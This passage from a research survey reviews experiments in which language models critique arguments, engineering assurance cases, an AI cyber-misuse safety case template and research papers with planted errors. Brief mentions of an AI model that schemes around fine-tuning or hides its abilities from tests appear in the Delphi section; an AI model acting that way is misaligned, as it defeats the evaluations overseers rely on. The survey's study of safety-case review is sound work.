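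However, Feng and Hunter tell DeepSeek in advance whether one statement is meant to support or attack the other. Much of the gain may therefore come from the logic recovering an answer the model had already been given. A reviewer of a safety case doesn't have that answer, because the reviewer is trying to find out whether the evidence supports the claim.

Teaching models to reconstruct arguments may still be worthwhile. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes an engine that reconstructs arguments automatically, and reports that training models on its output improved their performance on other critical-thinking tasks.

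### How far people agree on what is missing

Pastor and Oostdijk also use logic, but they have people reconstruct the arguments. Five annotators worked on 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with at least three annotators per tweet. They decided whether a premise or conclusion was missing, split the argument into its parts and wrote out the missing part. In one example, someone refuses the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The missing premise, that vaccines cause infertility, is false, and the argument fails without it.

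The completed argument had to entail its conclusion. Pastor and Oostdijk point out that this requirement alone rules out almost nothing, because anyone can complete any argument by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". In the umbrella example, *r* → *u* is a premise of this kind, and it gives a reviewer nothing new to check.

The annotators therefore also had to fit each argument to an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of reasoning that usually holds but has exceptions. One scheme says that if a person in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, the assertion is true. When a tweet cites Deborah Birx, a US health official, as saying that nobody had proved the vaccine would prevent infection, its argument needs the premise that she is in a position to know, which a reader can dispute.

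Even with these rules, Pastor and Oostdijk found only moderate agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.52 across most of the corpus for whether anything was missing. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches, mainly because of differences between the annotators rather than the tweets. These figures cover only the labels, so two annotators who write different missing premises for the same tweet count as agreeing. For one tweet about false vaccine data, one annotator reconstructed an argument about the false data itself, and another reconstructed one about a political agenda of control.

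Annotation was also slow, at an estimated 7.5 tweets an hour, and annotators reported that the quality of their work dropped after two hours a day. A corpus of safety cases annotated in the same detail would presumably have to be small.

Pastor and Oostdijk then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect tweets with something missing. In a test on 149 held-out tweets, it found 61 per cent of such tweets when trained on the annotators' majority label, and 71 per cent when trained on probabilities that preserved their disagreements. The second version was right about 54 per cent of the tweets it flagged. The experiment was preliminary, and the two versions also used different penalties for errors. Still, the result is some reason for a safety-case benchmark to record which assumption each expert chose instead of a single right answer.

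### Questions that challenge an argument

Each argumentation scheme, or pattern of argument, comes with critical questions about the ways such an argument can fail. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, draws on a catalogue of about sixty schemes and scores an argument partly by the share of applicable questions answered. Suppose someone says they skipped sunscreen yesterday and were fine, so you don't need it today. The critical questions are whether today's weather is similar and whether your skin is like theirs. A safety case that relies on tests of an earlier AI model follows the same pattern, so a reviewer should ask whether the earlier model and the current one are alike in the ways that matter.

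Critical questions are closer to defeaters than to missing premises, and a critic can ask one without settling on the exact wording of the premise it challenges. In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed using language models to write them. They found that questions from the schemes' templates were mostly about relations between premises, while those generated by the models were mostly requests for evidence. Asking for evidence is a reasonable response to a stated assumption, but asking how the premises fit together is more likely to bring up an unstated warrant. Using the templates could therefore help a model generate questions it would otherwise omit.

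For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a test from 220 contributions to debates on subjects such as US politics and airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, counting a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eleven models, wrote useful questions 57 per cent of the time, averaged over three automatic scoring methods. Many of its questions asked what evidence supported a claim. Two Qwen models relied on similar templates but scored lower, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri attribute Claude's advantage to its choice of claims. Choosing which claim to question is the part of the task most like finding a weak assumption.

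The benchmark was also the basis of a competition. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, report that 13 teams submitted three questions for each of 34 texts. The winning system had GPT-4o write eight candidates per text, half of them tied to argumentation schemes, and then had GPT-4o select the best three. Of its 102 questions, 69 counted as useful, or 67.6 per cent, compared with 52.9 per cent for the better of two simple baselines. (The winning team's own paper, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, by Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), describes a system built from two small open models. The team tried several configurations.)

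The winners based only half of their candidate questions on argumentation schemes, because the schemes made the questions more useful but also more alike. This is a reason to combine a checklist of schemes with an open-ended search when examining a safety case, since many versions of the same doubt would not help a reviewer much.

The automatic scorer had given the winning run only 50 per cent. It compared each new question with a list of questions people had already labelled, and gave no credit where it found no match. When the organisers read the unmatched questions, they judged 18 useful. An answer key for safety cases would likewise give no credit for a sound doubt that its writers had not thought of.

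Models did poorly when they judged questions themselves instead of using an answer key. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models to label questions as useful or not, and measured their agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.1. Claude scored 0.57 when it only had to match new questions to ones that people had labelled, and the human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.54. Several teams in the competition also found that their classifiers labelled most questions as useful.

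Current models are far stronger than these, but *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 argumentation tasks, finds that assessing the quality of an argument is the hardest skill for the five model families it covers. Larger models do better, especially at finding arguments and reasoning about them. If quality is also the hardest thing to assess in safety cases, a model may be better at listing assumptions than at ranking them.

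In one of the competition's texts, Hillary Clinton discusses a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, the moderator of a presidential debate accuses Donald Trump of having lied for years, and many systems wrote questions that pressed the accusation instead of challenging it. A critic of a safety case could similarly invent the contents of a document it cannot see or adopt the authors' point of view.

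### From everyday arguments to safety cases

Most arguments can be completed in several ways, and the choice determines what a reviewer attacks. Feng and Hunter's work on graphs includes the argument that landfills are bad for handling rubbish because they smell. When they asked for a single missing premise, DeepSeek wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which few people would dispute. When they asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, and that decomposition releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. A critic might object that some smells are harmless. This would defeat the chain but not the original argument, whose author may only have meant that smells are unpleasant. A critic of a safety case should therefore say which completion its doubt applies to, so that the case's authors can reply if they never relied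 on that completion.

None of these benchmarks scores a system on finding the most doubtful premise. In the warrant task, the right answer is the premise that makes the argument work, whether or not it is true. A critical question counts as useful if it could challenge any argument in the text, so three questions about side issues receive the full score.

The texts are also much shorter than safety cases. The tweets average 29 words or word fragments and the debate contributions about 740 characters, whereas a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages. A premise that seems to be missing from one step may appear, with support, in another chapter, so a critic has to look for it before reporting a gap. Pastor and Oostdijk mostly limited their annotators to one implicit proposition per argument, while a safety case may have dozens.

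Everyday arguments also demand less specialist knowledge than safety cases. Habernal and colleagues found almost no link between people's scores on the warrant task and their familiarity with the topic, but reviewers of safety cases need to know a good deal about the system to see what is missing. Models have missed implicit assumptions in an engineering case.

The techniques probably transfer better than the scores do. Reversing the claim, for instance, needs no training data and works on one step of an argument at a time. In the invented hacking case, a reviewer or a language model would start from the opposite claim, that the AI model can give attackers serious help, and try to explain its low score. One possible explanation is that the testers allowed it a single attempt at each task and no tools. This reveals D, the unstated premise that the tests drew out the AI model's full ability.

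## Experiments with models on engineering assurance cases

Researchers have used language models to critique assurance cases for a particle accelerator, a drone, several car systems and an infusion pump. These arguments are technical, and experts had already recorded doubts about some of them, so the experiments resemble safety case review more closely than argument-mining benchmarks do. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The experimental designs matter more because they show how hard it is to tell whether a model has found a real weakness.

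### Matching the experts' doubts

CoDefeater was the first experiment in which a model had to find defeaters in a real case. Gohar and Lutz took 61 claims from an assurance case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system must dump the particle beam before it damages the machine. The case's developers had recorded their doubts as part of the argument, and Gohar and Lutz used these 103 defeaters as an answer key. They added six claims from their own team's case for a drone's battery, and a team member who knew the subject wrote 20 defeaters for those claims.

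The researchers used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They prompted it to act as an expert safety analyst and find every unique defeater for each claim. They gave it one claim at a time, with no worked examples and no description of the system. Two of the researchers then compared its answers with the key and marked each of the experts' defeaters as a complete match, a partial match or no match. Their marks agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance).

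In both cases, GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the experts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 in total, or about 14 per cent. This is a good result for an early model that was given only one sentence about the system at a time. The battery result can't be explained by memorised published answers, because the team had only recently written that case. GPT-3.5 also gave useful reasons for some defeaters. For one about incorrect readings, for example, it suggested that the sensors might be badly calibrated, which is close to the doubt about the drone's battery monitor.

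Gohar and Lutz then asked repeatedly for more defeaters to the battery claims, and got five feasible ones that their own list lacked:

- A failed component on board drains the battery.
- An emergency elsewhere forces the drone to fly for longer.
- The drone misses a waypoint and the pilot has to go back to it.
- Attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use up power.
- The drone has to keep dodging something, such as attacking birds.

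Gohar and Lutz point out that birds attack drones quite often, so the suggestion about birds is realistic, though it sounds invented. Other suggestions, such as defeaters due to budget constraints, were redundant or far-fetched.

These results measure recall with no limit on the number of doubts. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many defeaters GPT-3.5 wrote or how many were worthless, so readers can't calculate its false-alarm rate. If it had written eight doubts per claim, an analyst would have had 488 to read for the collider alone. The partial matches may also include vague doubts that touch on what the expert meant.

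The experiment didn't involve any ranking either. Showing one claim at a time makes ranking almost impossible, because the effect of a doubt depends on the rest of the argument. In the invented hacking case, a critic that received only the claim "the automatic grader marked the answers correctly" could not know that people rechecked the marks. Gohar and Lutz recommend that later studies use combinations of claims and check whether the evidence addresses the doubts.

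### Faults in the system and faults in the argument

Gohar and Lutz found that some of the 17 misses required knowledge of the system that the prompt didn't supply, and that GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that challenged an implicit assumption. In their example, two loops in the collider's protection system carry a 10 MHz signal. The claim is that the controllers will withdraw permission for the beam, and so trigger a dump, only if they detect a loss of that signal in either loop.

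In their defeater, the experts questioned whether 10 MHz was the right signal to monitor. If another signal of similar frequency were present, the controllers might mistake it for the real one and keep indicating that the beam had permission to run. The claim therefore rests on an unstated assumption that any signal in the loop is the system's own. The human analysts questioned this assumption, but GPT-3.5 did not. The safety argument also seems to depend on it, since the protection system could leave a dangerous beam running if the assumption were false.

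By contrast, all five new defeaters for the drone describe something going wrong with the drone or its flight, and none concerns the evidence that the battery has enough charge. Graydon and Lehman, who work on aviation safety at NASA, point out in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) that published examples of defeaters are also sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power. Engineers already look for these in their safety analysis, so a model that lists them may be repeating existing work.

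Five finds and one described miss are limited evidence, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 was better at thinking of ways a machine could fail than ways an argument could. This difference matters a lot for frontier AI, because a critic of the invented hacking case might think of a dozen ways criminals could use the model without asking whether the tests showed the model's full ability.

Giving the model more information about the system might help. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues at York University in Toronto approached this in two steps with GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model. The first step, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2023), was a quiz of 22 questions about a notation that includes defeaters. Some asked what types of defeater exist, and others asked for a sample claim with a defeater. Two researchers rated the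 answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and likened this to a grade of A. Graydon and Lehman object to such quizzes because the answers are in manuals on the internet. Someone can also know every type of defeater without being able to find one in an unfamiliar argument.

For *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, the York team moved on to nine fragments of real cases from the collider and aviation. They varied the prompt in two ways, by adding a worked example and by adding information about the system from the paper that described it. They judged the quality of the results to be "relatively moderate". Such information can also help only to a limited extent, because the people who wrote the description may share the assumption that the model is supposed to question. For example, a description of the collider that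 calls the 10 MHz signal the beam permit signal would, if anything, make GPT-3.5's mistake more likely.

The reversal technique from argument mining, which none of these experiments used, might work better for cases like this. A critic would suppose that the beam is running when it should have stopped, then try to explain why the controllers still detect a signal in the loop.

### When experts disagree about the doubts

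People can judge each of the model's doubts directly instead of using an answer key. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, an early proposal to use models for this task, left such an evaluation for later work. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) carried one out on 171 defeaters that GPT-4 generated for two industrial cases. One was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and the other was for the collider. The cases' developers confirmed that 25 per cent of the defeaters were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

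Some of the other 75 per cent may have been valid, because the developers were judging criticism of their own work. Still, a reviewer who expects three unconfirmed doubts for every confirmed one has to decide which to follow up first.

Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, gives an example of a useless doubt, that the cruise control case might have overlooked some factor. This is true of every safety case. A better doubt is that the case doesn't consider incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives behind a particular claim may be incomplete. The team asked GPT-4 to state what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. About 52 per cent of the defeaters (doubts) gave concrete information on all three points, and about 5 per cent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

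Eight practitioners also used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 30 per cent of the defeaters in this study came only from the model and about 23 per cent only from the practitioners. This is some of the best evidence that a model can add to what engineers find, though the sample is small. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

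Viger argues that invented faults are fairly safe mistakes in this task because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. This seems only partly right. An engineer who spends a week refuting invented doubts has less time for the real ones, and may end up more confident in the case than the search justifies.

Experts' ratings of these defeaters were unreliable. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) reexamined the data, in which two reviewers had rated each part of a defeater 0 (absent or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Agreement between the reviewers (kappa) on the location of the flaw was 0.44 for the cruise control and 0.33 for the collider. On the flaw itself, it was 0.38 and 0.17. Agreement on the reason was hardly better than chance, at −0.02 and 0.15.

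The reviewers gave the same mark to the reasons for 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56 per cent. Kappa is negative because both gave most reasons the top mark, so they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance. Kappa penalises disagreement heavily when nearly all marks are high, but an expert who differs from a colleague on 44 per cent of the reasons is still a poor standard for judging a model.

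One of the collider defeaters generated by GPT-4 shows why these judgements are hard. The defeater is that the case relies entirely on one system to detect dangerous losses from the beam, and assumes that its warnings will always be timely. GPT-3.5 had trouble with this kind of implicit assumption. In their example rating, Rohlinger and colleagues give the flaw and location a score of 2, but the reason only 1 because it is a broad assumption about faults. The same objection could be made about any monitor, but it does identify a single point of failure. Whether that is a serious weakness depends on whether the collider has another way to detect the losses, which a score for specific wording doesn't measure.

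### Training a program to settle the disagreement

Rohlinger and colleagues wanted to replace these subjective ratings with automatic ones. They used BERT, the 2018 language model, to turn the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained small classifiers to predict the marks for the flaw and the reason. Some versions also used a measure of how closely the defeater's wording resembled the part of the case it attacked.

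The training data were almost all defeaters on which the two experts agreed (32 for the cruise control and 42 for the collider), plus some artificial examples of rare marks. The test data were defeaters on which they disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.84 out of 1 and conclude that their method reduces subjectivity.

But if one expert gives a reason 1 and the other gives it 2, no prediction can match both. The 0.84 therefore seems to count a match with either expert as correct. Against one expert at a time, the same classifier's F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The distribution of its marks makes the high figure even less impressive:

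| Test data | Top marks from the classifier | Kappa between the experts | Kappa with expert 1 | Kappa with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, flaw | 36 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cruise control, reason | 40 of 42 | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Collider, flaw | 47 of 50 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Collider, reason | 46 of 50 | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

Neither expert gave a 0 to the flaw or reason of any defeater in the test data, so all their disagreements were between 1 and 2. A program that gave everything a 2 would therefore match one of them whenever they disagreed. The counts of marks and the kappas in the table together show that it would match at least one expert on about 93 per cent of all the flaws and reasons. The classifier came close to giving everything a 2.

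Rohlinger and colleagues also report that agreement improved by roughly 40 per cent when the classifier replaced one expert. However, the experts' kappas in the table are low because the researchers had selected the defeaters on which the experts disagreed. Random marks would have a kappa of about zero with either expert, also a large improvement on −0.50.

Disputed labels can show which expert a program tends to agree with, but not which expert is right. The researchers could have held back some of the agreed defeaters to test whether the classifier had learned anything from the rest. For the disputed ones, they would need information from a source other than the two experts, such as a third opinion or a record of whether the developers later changed the argument. Even a classifier that passed these tests would be judging the wording of a doubt, since it has no information about what the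 collider contains.

### Models as reviewers of whole cases

Yu and colleagues gave models entire arguments instead of single claims. They chose four published cases written in GSN, including one for the part of a self-driving car that predicts where other vehicles will go, and one for an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The cases were small, with at most 76 elements each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each case against the four stages of Kelly's review process, from comprehension to criticism and defeat. Using three kinds of prompt and running each five times produced 960 reviews.

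Each review included a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual scores did not agree. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the criteria and prompts. For the criticism and defeat criterion, it was −0.15, about zero and 0.15 with the three prompts.

The four models' scores disagreed, which suggests that not all of the models were good judges of the cases. The four cases may also have been about equally good, which would have left little to agree on. Either way, a developer could not use these scores to decide which of two arguments needed more work, and the result might change with the choice of model.

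Some of the faults the models reported did not exist. In the infusion pump case, two different goals share the label G3. One is that the design mitigates overinfusion, which nothing in the diagram supports. The other is that the design mitigates underinfusion, which further goals and evidence support. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. A developer who checked the underinfusion goal first and found its evidence might dismiss the whole comment and miss the real gap. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, reported the missing support for overinfusion and suggested adding test results or clinical data.

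The models also tended to object to documents that a case cited but that the researchers hadn't supplied. Yu and colleagues consider this the main reason the reviews for expressive sufficiency, the third of Kelly's stages, were often unhelpful. The same problem is likely with a system card or risk report that refers to unpublished tests. A critic needs some way to distinguish weak evidence from evidence in a file it wasn't given.

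Other doubts were true but too general to be useful. For the self-driving car, DeepSeek-R1 identified one set of operational testing logs that supports two goals, one about design and one about operation. This is useful to know, because a fault in the logs would damage two parts of the argument. The model's defeater was that if the logs don't cover both goals comprehensively, they may not support both. But that applies to any evidence, since evidence that doesn't cover a goal doesn't support it. To make the defeater specific, the model would have had to read the logs or name a driving situation they probably omit.

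Two people developed guidelines for judging the reviews by rating a sample separately, but only one of them rated all 960. On a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful), reviews for criticism and defeat averaged between 3.4 and 4.55 when the prompt was a plain request. The averages improved to between 2.7 and 3.55 when the prompt set out the steps of the review. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Given Rohlinger and colleagues' findings about expert agreement, the smaller differences are weak evidence, because a second rater might have ranked the models differently.

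Yu and colleagues say they had no ground truth, partly because companies keep their reviews confidential, so they couldn't calculate recall or count false alarms. But anyone could verify some of the faults in the cases, including the duplicated labels and the unsupported goals. The models usually found at least half of the duplicates and missed some of the unsupported goals. Ordinary software can find every repeated label, so these misses are weak evidence of whether a model can criticise an argument, but they support SCSC's suggestion of leaving some checks on form to conventional software.

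### Estimating how doubtful a premise is

The experiments above all asked models to find or describe doubts. Barrett and colleagues asked how likely the doubts were to be correct, which is one of the two factors in an assumption's weakness. Their study is also the only one here that used a frontier AI safety case, the template for cyber misuse. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

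Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability. The process stopped if the estimates had a standard deviation of less than 10 percentage points. Otherwise the copies received a summary and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose estimates changed less from round to round, though those copies may not have been more accurate.

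They first tried the method on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The copies' probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events with a forecast of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.) But a well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to rank questions by likelihood. If half of all questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. The copies did give less extreme probabilities than the site. Their estimates also tended to vary more on questions that they got wrong, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

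They then applied the method to eight defeaters from the template:

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut the system down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
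| Developers have limited sight of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

Over ten repetitions, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage over human judgement. But most neighbours in the table are only one or two points apart, so the order of the first six could easily change from one run to the next. The only clear result is that the copies considered scheming much less likely than the other entries. All 50 experts are the same model, so repeating the process can't reveal an error that every copy shares.

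The wording of the defeaters adds to the problem. A Metaculus question has a date and an outcome, whereas "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither. Read literally, it is almost certainly true, since some attacks do stay undisclosed. But a safety case depends on whether enough of them stay undisclosed long enough to make the developer's response too late. An estimate of 69 per cent could refer to either reading, and a reviewer who used it to rank the premise would not know which.

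Identifying the weakest assumption requires knowing each doubt's effect on the conclusion as well as its probability. Scheming has the lowest probability in the table, but a model that could hide its abilities from the tests might invalidate most of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues calculate the effect of each doubt from the structure of the argument rather than asking the copies to estimate it. Nobody has compared the copies' estimates with those of security experts for the same eight doubts, or with what later happened.

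### What these experiments leave untested

Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific evidence to support the enthusiasm for language models in certification. They found 14 works, six of them about generating defeaters. Only eight of the 14 reported any study of how well the models performed. Most of those studies tested a model's knowledge of notation or checked whether it could reproduce something people had already written. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the work demonstrated an ability that would extend to a full safety argument.

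They give two main reasons. The models might have encountered the published examples in training, and the examples were small academic ones that leave out much of what real certification requires. The first objection is weaker for new material such as the drone's battery case. The second applies to nearly everything above, since even the collider experiments used single claims or fragments. They also describe language models as systems that reproduce patterns without regard for truth. That description fits current models poorly because they are much better at reasoning, but the experiments they criticised still have the same weaknesses.

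Graydon and Lehman's question about alternatives deserves more attention. If models do well because they have learned common patterns of doubt, engineers might do as well with a printed checklist. None of the experiments included a checklist group. Adding one to a study like Viger's, with the same time limit for everyone, would be easy and would show whether the model contributes anything specific to the case. Graydon and Lehman also warn that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

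No published experiment appears to have tested a model from 2026 as a critic of an engineering assurance case. Recent work has focused on other tasks. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), for example, uses models to write cases that show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It reports that most existing methods rely on a model's general knowledge instead of documents about the product, so the resulting arguments can be correct in form but wrong about the system. A model used as a critic shares this problem, since it can raise an expert-sounding doubt that the product's test reports already resolve.

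Current models can read far more of a case than the single sentences that GPT-3.5 received, so they would probably find more of the implicit assumptions it missed. Researchers don't know how many more these models would find, or whether they would put the important ones first. Testing this would require whole cases with their supporting documents, and a record of which doubts turned out to matter.

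Such records are rare, but teams would produce them during ordinary reviews if they used Defeater Cards, a documentation format that Gohar and colleagues proposed in 2026. Each card records who or what raised a doubt, the reasons for it, its severity and likelihood, and how the team resolved it. The cards also preserve the arguments about doubts that the team rejected. With enough cards, researchers could give a model the version of a case from before the review and check whether its first few doubts include the one that forced a change. They could use the rejected doubts to count false alarms, although the team would have been wrong to reject some of them.

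## Experiments with known errors in research papers

Like a safety case, a research paper argues from evidence to a claim and relies on premises that its authors don't defend. Researchers can test a model critic on papers whose flaw they already know, either because they planted it or because the authors later admitted it. They can then score the critic without relying on expert ratings, which were very inconsistent for the collider's defeaters.

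In 2023, Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. It did worse when simply asked to review the papers, according to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). Many later experiments have therefore asked for errors directly. Their scores show how many errors a model can find when told to look for them, which is probably more than it would mention in an ordinary review.

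### Planting an error that breaks a claim

Xi and colleagues wanted errors that would matter to a paper's conclusion. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and automated the work:

1. A language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports it. The prompt asks for a realistic mistake that a master's student would not easily notice without reading the paper in depth.
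3. Fresh copies of the same model remove errors that are invalid or look too easy. Another copy then searches the altered paper, and the pipeline drops any error that it finds.
4. The researchers compile the remaining versions as PDFs and keep one per paper from each of the two models.

This produced 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. Only about 5 per cent of GPT-5's original 9,154 errors survived.

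One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to get assigned to each other's submissions. Conference software matches reviewers to papers using a text-similarity score, *T*, and the reviewers' own bids. In the original paper, the matching score is half of *T*, and a bid doubles that score. In the altered version, a bid adds 0.1 instead. For a typical *T* of 0.52, this reduces the effect of a bid from 0.26 to 0.1. The paper still reports that colluders can get up to 30 per cent of the papers they want without being detected, but the method it describes no longer supports that result.

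The model under test receives the PDF and returns up to ten excerpts, with the most serious error first. It scores a hit if any excerpt matches a passage in the answer key, either in the opinion of a language model or by this measure, which has to exceed 0.5:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one excerpt into the other) / (words in the longer excerpt)

The automatic scores agreed closely with human annotators, but a hit shows only that the model quoted a passage in the answer key. Besides the planted error, the key includes passages that the error makes false, which in the collusion paper are the sentences that state the 30 per cent result. A critic that always quoted a paper's headline claims would therefore score some hits without noticing anything wrong.

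### Finding the error and ranking it

| Model | Hit with first excerpt | Within first three | Within first ten | Median number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from giving more excerpts. It beats Gemini by 19 points when all ten excerpts count, but by less than four when only the first three do.

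The models were also better at finding the error than at ranking it first. When GPT-5 quoted the right passage, it ranked that passage first 23 per cent of the time. A random ordering of nine excerpts would put the right passage first about 11 per cent of the time if only one excerpt matched, so the ranking carries a little information. Some of these papers may contain other real flaws that deserved to be ranked first.

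The hit rates are low partly by design, because the pipeline removed the easy errors, so they don't estimate how often a model would miss a real mistake. They do show how much the result of a single search depends on chance. GPT-5 had already missed each of its own errors once before they entered the benchmark. When Xi and colleagues tested it again, it found 31 per cent of them, although the more lenient scoring may account for part of this.

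### Errors of four kinds and three sizes

A much newer experiment sorts the errors by kind and severity. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They made four versions of each paper. One was clean, and each of the others had four errors, one of each kind:

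- **Citations.** A subtle error changes a cited figure from 14.3 to 16.5 per cent, and a blatant one reverses what the cited paper concluded.
- **Numbers.** A subtle error changes 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A blatant one splits a whole into 40 and 75 per cent.
- **Mathematics.** These range from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation that adds quantities with different units.
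- **General issues.** These range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

The twelve systems included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a short and a long prompt. With the short prompt, a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors, Claude 36.7 per cent and Gemini 11.9 per cent. The gap between the best and worst was almost 49 percentage points in astrophysics and almost 53 in machine learning. The long prompt, which had nearly 6,000 words and detailed instructions for each kind of error, roughly halved both gaps, mainly by helping the weaker models. The share of machine learning errors that Gemini found rose from 11 to 51 per cent.

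Stronger models have come out since, but given the spread, readers still learn very little from a report that "an AI model reviewed this safety case and found no serious flaws" unless the developer names the model and the prompt.

The next table shows the share of errors found with the long prompt. The figure before the slash is for astrophysics, and the one after it is for machine learning. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could execute programs. SKEPTHICAL is the team's own reviewer, which uses several models and tools.

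| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58% | 80 / 91% | 76 / 91% | 73 / 84% | 61 / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58% | 79 / 84% | 55 / 78% | 58 / 69% | 53 / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27% | 58 / 58% | 45 / 62% | 36 / 58% | 37 / 51% |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60% | 91 / 87% | 71 / 71% | 56 / 76% | 61 / 73% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 47 / 53% | 80 / 91% | 74 / 78% | 82 / 84% | 71 / 77% |

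The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service that the team ran only on astrophysics, found 41 per cent. Two small open models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3 per cent in either field. Leaving out those two, the average detection rates by severity were:

| Kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9 / 22% | 13 / 31% | 24 / 52% |
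| Numbers | 54 / 57% | 59 / 70% | 72 / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47 / 55% | 40 / 59% | 59 / 64% |
| General issues | 54 / 71% | 41 / 45% | 69 / 81% |

The systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, but among general issues they found clear errors least often. The subtle general issues are mostly cosmetic, such as "affect" for "effect", while the clear ones include a method that doesn't match the results and an appeal to "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere in the paper. The systems were better at finding the spelling mistakes than errors like the missing checks, which would matter far more to a reviewer of a safety case.

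### What tools add

SKEPTHICAL divides a review among four modules. The citation module picks out up to ten important statements that rely on other papers, plus up to three that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers and has a model compare each statement with its source. In the numbers module, two models from different companies extract figures independently, and ordinary code checks the arithmetic where the two models agree. The mathematics module uses computer algebra, and the general module merges reports from models made by three companies.

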